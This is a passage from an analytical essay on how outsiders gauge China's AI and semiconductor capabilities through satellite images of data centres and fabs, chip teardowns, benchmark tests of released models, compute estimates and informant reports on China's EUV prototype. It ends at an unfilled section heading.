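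Physical evidence is better at exposing exaggeration. In August 2026 the Chinese company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports Envision's claim that the campus supports a million AI processors and has a planned capacity of 2 GW. But SemiAnalysis researchers visited in September, and Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* gives their figures as 120 MW built and 800 MW planned. Dividing 120 MW among a million processors gives each 120 watts, about a sixth of what an H100 draws by itself, so the million-processor figure can only describe a future campus. The site also has no conventional central chiller plant, so a model that relies on counting chillers would have to change.

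### How much of the world's computing analysts have found

Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these made up 10–20% of the world's capacity in early 2025. They worked mainly from company announcements, existing lists and web searches, and checked their coverage against estimates of chip production and ownership. Coverage was very uneven, with the list including about 43% of Meta's computing power but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China.

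The team included Chinese speakers, but the announcements they found of Chinese systems often left out the type and number of chips. Some gave a performance figure without specifying whether it was for 8-bit or 16-bit calculations. Others gave one total for several campuses or counted server racks, which are hard to convert into a number of chips. Publicity had also become risky for the owners. The United States had sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing organisations after announcements of new machines, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers.

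Pilz and colleagues think they found 10–20% of China's AI computing, about the same share as they found elsewhere. That range relies on an estimate of the Chinese total by the market research firm IDC. But they found only 2% of the Nvidia chips made for China, which is hard to reconcile with the higher share unless many of the systems they recorded used other chips or had no chip type listed.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's newer database of data centres, which does use images, covered 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by 3 December it covered 46%. The 90% range for the 46% figure is 30% to 79%, because nobody knows exactly how much computing power the world has.

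Most of these sites are in the United States, so coverage of China is probably much lower. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but its 81,000 H100-equivalents are less than 5% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates the country has. The rest must be spread over many sites, most of them probably smaller.

### Chip factories from above

Satellite images are good at showing how fast a fab is being built. *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, describes a research note that used images from China's Jilin-1 satellites to check plants that Micron and TSMC are building in the United States and Asia. Construction at Micron's sites largely matched what the company had announced. The images could not confirm TSMC's plan to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona plant in 2027, because what a fab makes depends on the machines inside it.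 Substations, water treatment and gas tanks limit how much a fab could produce, but a plant can run far below that limit.

The best-known investigation of this kind is the *Financial Times*'s work on three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reproduces two of its satellite images, from 2022 and April 2025, which show the complex before and after most of the building work. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, the newspaper noticed that the factories shared a distinctive style. That suggests a connection, though a shared architect or local developer could also explain the resemblance. People familiar with the matter said that Huawei was behind all three plants, and sources also said that Huawei's own plant would make 7-nanometre chips.

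Other sources disputed who owned the plants. DIGITIMES reports that the one the *Financial Times* had identified as Huawei's was more likely to belong to SwaySure, a memory maker. It also cites a satellite analysis by The Elec that attributes three fabs to SwaySure. The newspaper had attributed one to SwaySure and another to SiCarrier, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Company registers might not settle the matter. Mobile World Live relays a claim by the American Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei hid its role in several fabs by registering them under other companies' names. The association represents some of Huawei's rivals, so it is not neutral.

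It matters which company is right because a memory plant, unlike a processor plant, might eventually ease Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, July 2026) describes plans by Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government for a memory fab in Shenzhen. If the report is correct, images of that site will be easier to interpret, but they still won't show its yield or output.

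### Would anyone notice a large secret site?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that data centres are hard to hide because of their size, and particularly because of their huge chillers. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, Epoch AI's analysts came across other large ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Epoch AI's success at measuring known data centres is weak evidence that it could find unknown ones. The companies in its database were mostly not hiding, and many had announced their sites, whereas a government with a covert programme would announce nothing. Epoch AI also expects to miss data centres so obscure that no news report or database mentions them, and standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. However, Epoch AI's coverage of 46% doesn't show that the rest is well hidden, because it is a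 small institute that concentrates on the largest American sites and has not searched everywhere. Intelligence agencies have more satellites and analysts.

A single 750 MW site would almost certainly appear in satellite images, but an analyst would still have to recognise it as an AI site, and no visible feature is unique to AI. Most ordinary data centres lack dense cooling, but scientific supercomputers and cryptocurrency mines need it too. Buildings with several tenants are even harder to assess, because the contracts governing who uses which chips are often secret.

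Observers also have limited time to detect construction. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Envision built its first 120 MW in less than a year, and xAI set up Colossus even faster, in an existing factory building. An observer who checks a region once a year could miss the construction and see only a finished industrial site.

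A developer could also divide the chips between sites. Fifty sites with 10,000 H100s each would need 15 MW apiece, less than half the reported average for an American data centre. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained large models across several campuses, and expect the practice to spread as single sites run short of power. Their dataset lists each campus as a separate machine because public reports almost never describe the connections between campuses. These connections are fibre-optic cables, usually underground, so satellite images could show every building in such a network without showing that the buildings were being used to train the same model.

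## Dismantled chips and tested models

Satellite images show the buildings where a country makes chips and trains AI models, but not how good those chips and models are. Outsiders can learn much more once a product is on sale, because they can then take the chip apart or test the model.

### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

The laboratory buys a phone or an accelerator card (a circuit board that carries an AI processor) and X-rays the package to see how the parts fit together. Technicians remove the memory and grind down the processor to expose its circuits. They also cut thin slices through the die and photograph the layers with an electron microscope. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies the elements in a sample, helps when an image is ambiguous. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, describe a slice that looked like an unusual logic circuit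 until spectroscopy showed they had cut through memory. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* lists much the same instruments for a separate analysis.

The most useful measurements are pitches, the distances at which wires or parts of transistors repeat. A name such as "7-nanometre" is only a label, so analysts compare a chip's pitches with those of chips from known factories.

Pitches also show how the factory printed the pattern. In Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres (nm). Older deep ultraviolet machines cannot print lines that close together, so a factory using them prints a coarser pattern, deposits material along its edges to double the number of lines, and then repeats the doubling. The chip's fins, the ridges of silicon that carry current, are about 32 nm apart, a quarter of the 128 nm spacing that Ahmad and Wagner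 think SMIC printed. Their slices of the chip let them distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but not identify the kind of light the factory used. To conclude that SMIC did not use EUV, analysts also need to know who has bought EUV machines.

Chip markings identify suppliers and sometimes dates. Ahmad and Wagner found memory with a Samsung part number in one version of Huawei's Mate 80 phone. In a more expensive version, they found memory from both Samsung and China's CXMT, including a package dated week 45 of 2025. A laboratory that opened only one phone could have concluded that Huawei relied entirely on Samsung, or that it no longer needed Samsung.

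### Huawei's phone processors

When Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro in 2023, it gave no information about the processor's power, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights, a Canadian firm that sells analyses of dismantled chips, measured the processor at 107 square millimetres, only 2% more than its predecessor, which TSMC had made with a 5 nm process. The size revealed little, but features on the die pointed to SMIC, and the pitches were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those of 5 nm chips. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the processor with its second 7 nm process, known as N+2.

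The finding surprised many people because, according to *Huawei Mate 60 Pro confirmed to use Chinese made chips*, the usual presumption was that Chinese chipmaking lagged far behind. But SemiAnalysis, where Ahmad and Wagner work, had already reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips. The bigger news in 2023 was that SMIC could make a complete phone processor at 7 nm.

The measurements did not settle whether export controls were working. TechInsights' vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, thought the chip showed the resilience of China's industry. Manners (2024), in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*, quotes Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, who thought the controls worked because the chip was "years behind" American ones. Both views fit the evidence, since one chip shows how advanced a factory is but not how fast it is improving.

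Observers had speculated that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 of late 2025 using a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, and found it significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* later reconstructed how SMIC had printed each layer.

Ahmad and Wagner also identified the process as N+3. Their firm had just started a competing teardown business and had good reason to find fault with TechInsights, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. They measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's much older 6 nm process. The circuit's basic building block had shrunk by 9.5% in height and width since N+2, so it took up 18% less area, which is modest progress for about two years.

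A single dimension can be very misleading. The Kirin's finest wires are closer together than the 36 nm spacing in Intel's latest processors, so comparing only this spacing would put SMIC ahead of Intel. Ahmad and Wagner used this comparison for their headline but admit that it is cherry-picked. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's best core at whole-number calculations and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient.

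### Huawei's AI processors

TechInsights' work on Huawei's AI chips revealed more about suppliers. In 2024 it bought a Huawei accelerator card and ground down the processor, apparently an Ascend 910B. The heise online article *Surprise* reports that TechInsights found TSMC technology in the chip, which was physical evidence of Huawei's forbidden purchases from TSMC.

TechInsights (2025) then obtained the next model, the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that several samples contained TSMC dies and older high-bandwidth memory, with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. This confirmed that Huawei still relied on foreign parts but did not show that it was still receiving them. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling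 these chips.

The samples also cannot rule out that SMIC made some of the dies. If a fifth of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, five samples picked at random would include none of them about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). In practice, samples are not random, because a laboratory can test only the chips it can obtain.

The type of memory in the newer Ascend 950PR is less certain. Epoch AI relies partly on a purported photograph, in which the memory seems too far from the processor to be high-bandwidth memory. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a working 950PR and list its memory as high-bandwidth, as Huawei's software does. Huawei may have kept that label from earlier chips, and opening the package should settle the question. Shan and Patel confirmed the two-die design without opening the package, by timing each core's access to the same memory addresses. The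 times fell into two groups, one for each die.

In October 2025 China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list", according to ARY News' *Huawei Mate 80 series uses improved China-made chip*. The firm still published its Kirin 9030 findings two months later.

### Why a working chip reveals neither yield nor volume

Factories throw away dies that fail testing, so every die that reaches a laboratory has passed. A chip looks the same whether the factory's yield was 20% or 60%, and whether the factory made 50,000 chips or 5 million.

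Analysts can still make educated guesses about production. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that SMIC's N+3 process is not viable for data-centre chips, because yields would be low on such large dies. Yet Epoch AI believes that SMIC uses this process to make the Ascend 950's dies, and expects Huawei to produce the chip in large numbers in 2026. TechInsights could be right about the yield and still wrong about production, because Huawei can accept heavy losses if it has no better supplier. TechInsights also acknowledges that China might continue out of national pride.

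The range of products on sale hints at yield. Shan and Patel found many variants of the Ascend 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They think only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as lesser models. But Nvidia does the same with its weaker dies, and nobody outside Huawei knows how many of each variant Huawei makes.

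### Testing released models

Outsiders can test an AI model without knowing how its developer built it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on chips it had rented. CAISI used nine sets of tasks in five fields. The table shows six of these sets, with scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

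| Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

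To combine the results, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and chooses the values that best fit the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an 80% chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 would have about a 24% chance.

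The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 roughly matched two-month-old American models on the tests in DeepSeek's own report, but performed like the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. The Cipher Brief (2026) reports that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of roughly three to six months. CAISI's figure is more credible than one based on the developer's choice of tests, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. Two of them, PortBench and CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that are not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on them. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking PortBench for flaws, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result.

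Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many tests. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Converting scores to months adds uncertainty. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 9.4 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap equals about eight months. Given the uncertainty in V3.2's score alone, the gap could be anywhere from six to 11 months.

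Estimates of how far one model is behind another also depend on how the gap in scores is converted into time. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best models with published weights, from any country, have been an average of eight points or four months behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months. Progress comes in jumps, so the time since a rival first reached a given score can differ a lot from the time implied by the average rate.

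In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which reopened the debate about the gap between Chinese and US models. Across the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose the tests, so they probably favour its model.

### What DeepSeek's model reveals about its computing

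When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can also estimate how much computing went into training it. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters during training takes about four more per parameter.

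DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. Anyone can count the parameters in the published file, but the token count comes only from DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens, the estimate would double.

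DeepSeek also stated that the training took 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If so, each chip ran at about a third of its peak speed for 16-bit calculations, or a sixth of its peak for the 8-bit calculations that DeepSeek mostly used. Both figures are plausible, so the claim is at least physically possible.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the 2.8 million hours of chip time for the final training of one DeepSeek model cost $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek itself pointed out, but many people took it as the cost of building the company's AI. Some thought it contradicted SemiAnalysis's estimate in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Both numbers could be right, because SemiAnalysis was estimating the company's whole stock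 of chips, which could have supplied that much chip time in 56 hours if all running at once. The model's weights don't show which chips DeepSeek used, so they cannot be used to confirm or refute a US House committee's conclusion, reported by The Cipher Brief, that it relied partly on restricted chips.

Test scores are a poor basis for estimating training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek used for its R1 model, yet R1 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. This is partly because R1 reasons at length before it answers, which uses computing that the training figure leaves out. Epoch AI is confident about DeepSeek's figures because the company published so much, but it rates its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative and lists the training compute of most Claude and Gemini models as unknown.

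### Models that developers hold back

A released model shows only the least that its developer can do. The developer may have had the model for months, and may have a better one that outsiders cannot test. The gap between two developers' releases can therefore differ from the gap in what they can do:

true gap = gap between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in October and releases it in November. The releases are four months apart, but the American company held its model for six months and the Chinese company for one, so the true gap is nine months (4 + 6 − 1). If they had swapped holding times but kept the same release dates, the Chinese company would have finished one month before the American one (4 + 1 − 6 = −1).

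Holding times are hard to measure because companies seldom announce when they finish a model. One clue is the delay between announcement and release. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, but the version in Epoch AI's index came out on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. OpenAI may have kept improving the model in the meantime, so the delay is only a rough guide.

American developers also limit what outsiders can test. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its leading models on classified government networks, according to The Cipher Brief. Outside testers have no access to those networks. Companies block some abilities in the models they sell to the public, so a test of the public version can understate what the developer's own version can do.

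Outsiders disagree about how much China holds back. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger" than comparisons suggest. Such models surely exist, since every developer has unfinished work, but they are not necessarily better than the released ones. The eight-month gap that CAISI measured would disappear only if Chinese developers held back their models eight months longer than American developers do. A start-up would lose customers and publicity by waiting that long. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September. A military laboratory would not face this commercial pressure, but it would still need many of the chips that China is short of.

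### Learning from a rival's model

Test scores can also overstate what a developer could achieve alone, because the developer may have used distillation, which involves sending a stronger model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" against American models. Beijing rejected the accusation and said that many AI companies use distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that the agencies were making a more specific allegation, that Chinese firms had used unauthorised access to extract restricted capabilities. She added that the allegations were still contested.

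A distilled model has the abilities its scores show, so the source of those abilities matters little for judging what Chinese models can do today. It matters much more for predicting how Chinese developers would fare without access to American models. Distillation would also make estimates of the computing behind Chinese models too low, because they leave out the computing used to train the stronger model.

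In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 did well on familiar kinds of exam and worse on unpublished tasks. These results are equally consistent with distillation and with DeepSeek having concentrated on the kinds of question in public tests, so the scores cannot show which happened.

In September 2026, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending some of their users' requests to its Claude models. If this is true, anyone who tested these companies' models online may have been partly testing Claude. CAISI avoided the problem by running its own copy of DeepSeek V4, but outsiders can't do that when a model's weights are secret.

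Distillation also complicates the holding-time formula, because a follower can only distil a model it can access. A leader that keeps a model private for longer hides its own progress but may also slow the follower down.

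## Informants, leaks and official displays: China's EUV prototype

China's EUV prototype, the country's most closely watched lithography project, has not yet made a chip that laboratories could take apart, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from informants.

The project is an attempt to build an EUV machine like ASML's. In these machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors collect the light and project the chip's pattern onto the wafer. Producing the light is only an early step, because to make chips the machine also has to deliver enough of it to the wafer and line up each layer of the pattern with the one below.

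### The machine in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The team had particular trouble obtaining mirrors and other optics as good as those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

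The number of sources varies from claim to claim.

| Claim | Reuters' sources |
|---|---|
| The machine produces EUV light but has made no chips | Two people with knowledge of the project |
| Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved | The same two people and a third |
| Recruits work under false names | One person familiar with a recruitment; another confirmed the false identity cards |
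| The machine uses export-restricted Nikon and Canon parts | One of the people and an additional source |
| An institute in Changchun got the light into the optical system | One person |
| Huawei's chief executive briefs senior Chinese leaders | One person |

The secrecy was strict. One veteran ASML engineer received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, then found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. Huawei keeps its semiconductor teams apart. Team members often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the week. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk.

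The Chinese government runs the Shenzhen project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. Beijing had never hidden its wish to make advanced chips without foreign help, but its wider programme was opaque and it kept the Shenzhen laboratory secret.

Nobody outside the project has publicly claimed to have seen the machine run. Reuters did not report the power of the machine's light, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities responded to Reuters' questions. In October 2026 a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV equipment, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He gave no date and did not describe a machine, so he confirmed only what was already public.

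### Could outsiders have found it earlier?

Some of the evidence was public for years. China began a drive to recruit semiconductor experts abroad in 2019, and government documents that Reuters reviewed listed signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Two ASML employees in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

Hiring former ASML staff is a weak indicator of an EUV project because Chinese factories own many of ASML's older machines and need people to maintain them. China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). A recruit's speciality is stronger evidence. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, went to an optics institute in Shanghai, and no factory would need someone with his expertise for routine repairs. ASML could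 not easily have spotted this pattern of hiring because European privacy laws limit how far it can track former employees, and many of the recruits had recently retired.

Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An analyst who read them would have learned who was working on the light source and where. But a patent can describe an invention that its owner never built, and Reuters does not say that Lin's team built the light source in Shenzhen.

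Scientific papers can reveal more than patents because they usually include measurements. A secret project may forbid its scientists to publish, but the absence of papers can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An analyst could likewise have looked for EUV specialists who moved to China and then published nothing, although many of them would have stopped because they had retired.

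The Changchun institute in the table advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates and research grants of up to 4 million yuan. The advertisement showed that lithography was a priority there, but an institute might recruit this eagerly because its work was going well or because it was stuck.

Purchases of parts that fit only an EUV machine could have given a stronger clue. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so no Chinese factory should need spares for one, and this sign would almost never appear in an innocent case (see the earlier table on indicators). Purchases of older ASML lithography equipment, which auctions in China were still selling in October 2025, are much weaker evidence because ordinary chipmakers buy it too. However, a purchase of EUV parts would be hard to detect, because the project sometimes bought through chains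 of intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Public procurement notices, which C4ADS used to find restricted Nvidia chips at Chinese universities, would not show such a purchase.

There is little sign that anyone outside put these clues together. In April 2025 Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, but the passage Reuters quotes does not mention a lithography machine. Intelligence agencies may also have known about the prototype and not disclosed it. That same April, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. If Reuters' sources are right, the prototype was already producing light. Fouquet may still be right about a commercial machine, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

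Even an analyst who had collected all these clues could not have been sure that a complete machine existed, because hiring, patents and job advertisements would look much the same if China had only a few laboratories working on separate components. The two informants added that someone had put the components together and that the machine produced light.

### How analysts grade testimony

Many Western intelligence services grade a source and his information separately, because an honest person can be misinformed and a liar can sometimes tell the truth. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to F (impossible to judge), and the information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by others) to 6 (impossible to judge). To choose the grades, analysts consider what the source could have known, why he is talking, whether other sources are independent of him, and whether what he describes is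 physically possible.

Readers cannot easily judge how much Reuters' sources in the Shenzhen case knew first-hand, though Reuters presumably knows. The sources described the recruitment, the optics and the government's targets, but one of them also said that Huawei's teams do not know what the other teams work on. Unless the sources were fairly senior, some of what they described is probably hearsay.

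The sources' motives are just as uncertain. A proud engineer might exaggerate the project's success, and so might an official who wanted to persuade Washington that export controls had failed. But the sources also called the machine crude compared with ASML's, and those close to the project thought the official target of working chips by 2028 was too early. Someone who wanted to boast would have left that out, but someone who wanted tighter controls on second-hand parts might have included it, because the account shows how much the project depends on those parts. All the sources took a risk by talking, without the protection that a treaty might give whistleblowers.

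When a claim rests on only two main sources, it matters a great deal whether they are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the prototype exists, and that an informant in this position would report one 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it did not. One report raises her estimate to 67%, and a second, independent report raises it to 94%. If the second informant only heard about the machine from the first, the estimate stays at 67%. Repetition in the news can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* and many other articles have repeated the Reuters account without adding to its two main informants.

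The claim fits what physics and engineering allow. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and Chinese engineers can study existing machines. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the project was "technically feasible" and that the only question was timing. He would call it meaningful progress if the light source was reliable and powerful enough and did not produce too much contamination. The informants gave no figures for power, reliability or contamination, so the claim is plausible partly because it is modest. A claim that the machine was already mass-producing chips would deserve a much lower grade.

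A reader of the Reuters report would have to grade the sources F because they are anonymous, but could reasonably give the claim about the light a 2, or "probably true". The evidence is weaker than in the Bitterfeld case, where documents and samples backed up the informant. No outsider is known to have tested anything from Shenzhen.

### A suspected ASML machine in China

Officials' claims need the same scrutiny. In June 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised a different possibility with ASML. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Lutnick told the company's executives that Washington believed one of ASML's own EUV machines could be operating in China.

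This is hard to reconcile with the size of the machines. Liu (2026) notes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in huge cargo planes and needs extensive installation and servicing. ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one. The Commerce Department did not comment on whether it had evidence.

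Both sides had something to gain. Washington was considering a law to make allies match its export controls, and the proposal named ASML's equipment. ASML would be in serious trouble if the claim were true. Its denial covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it does not strictly rule out a resale by a customer, although ASML would probably notice if a machine it serviced disappeared. Alternatively, American officials may have picked up signs of the Shenzhen prototype and mistaken it for an ASML machine. The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines, so a second-hand description of it could sound like a description of an ASML machine. This is speculation, but it would explain the suspicion without anyone having secretly moved a 180-tonne machine.

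### The light source on display in Shanghai

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai, but did not switch it on. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company claims more than 15 watts of EUV light, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% Chinese components. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. The company also did not say whether the 90% refers to the number of components or their value, and a machine with 90% Chinese components by number could still use an imported laser and have its best mirrors made abroad.

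The company did publish enough to allow a rough check of the 15 watts. It says that the source uses a 1,000-watt laser and turns more than 2% of the laser's power into EUV light:

1,000 W × 0.02 = 20 W

So 15 watts is plausible if Langdao measured the light where the tin plasma emits it. ASML measures it at a point called the intermediate focus, after a mirror has collected it. To have 15 watts left there, Langdao would have to deliver 75% of the 20 watts. Even very good EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light that reaches them, and no mirror catches all of it. Unless the efficiency is well above 2%, the usable power must be lower than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware also suspects that Langdao measured at the plasma, and notes that the company has not shown a complete system for collecting the light.

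The source is far too weak for mass production, even if all 15 watts are usable, because commercial machines need roughly 500 watts and now produce more than 600. At the claimed efficiency, generating 500 watts would take a 25,000-watt laser, even before accounting for losses in the mirrors. In 2012, sources from the American supplier Cymer delivered up to 11 watts in early ASML machines, and the two companies took about six more years to reach 125 to 150 watts.

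Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, asked South Korean specialists why China would publicise such a weak source. ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports their answers. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks such announcements may be partly meant to show Washington that its restrictions are pointless and should be lifted. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure at home, where state-backed projects have to show results and publicity helps attract money. Ahn added that a Korean company could truthfully announce that it had made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, though this would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

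Another Chinese company's announcement fits Kim's explanation. In November 2026 EUVIC Optics said it had raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) and built China's first engineering prototype of a laser-driven EUV source, according to the Russian-language report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). But Langdao had shown its own laser-driven source the month before. EUVIC may have built its prototype before Langdao did, or it may define "engineering prototype" narrowly, but a company looking for investors has an obvious reason to claim to be first.

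However, a public display meant as a signal can also reflect real progress. A weak light source can still help engineers develop light-sensitive coatings and inspect masks. Langdao was founded only in 2024, so reaching 15 watts in two years would be quick, even with ASML's example to follow. China also hid the Shenzhen machine, which suggests its public displays are a poor guide to its most advanced work.

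China's older lithography machines offer some support for this more optimistic reading. Ahn recalled that China had announced a deep ultraviolet machine a few years earlier, and said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. But *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) relays a report that China has developed its own deep ultraviolet machines. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei backs suppliers of this equipment and connects them with chipmakers, including SMIC. These machines may not be fully Chinese. Citing the *Financial Times*, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the flagship model uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML.

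Some displays also show finished products. In November 2026 Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment showed machines for coarser patterns that it says Chinese factories already use. *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026) gives the company's figure of more than 10 million wafers processed. A machine handling 100 wafers an hour around the clock would process about 880,000 a year, so a dozen could reach that total in a year. The claim is believable, but it is little evidence about EUV, which needs different light and mirrors instead of lenses.

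The display in Shanghai is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies are working on EUV light sources, but weak evidence of how well those sources perform. It should hardly change estimates of the Shenzhen machine, since there is no public sign that Langdao was involved in it.

### What American intelligence says in public

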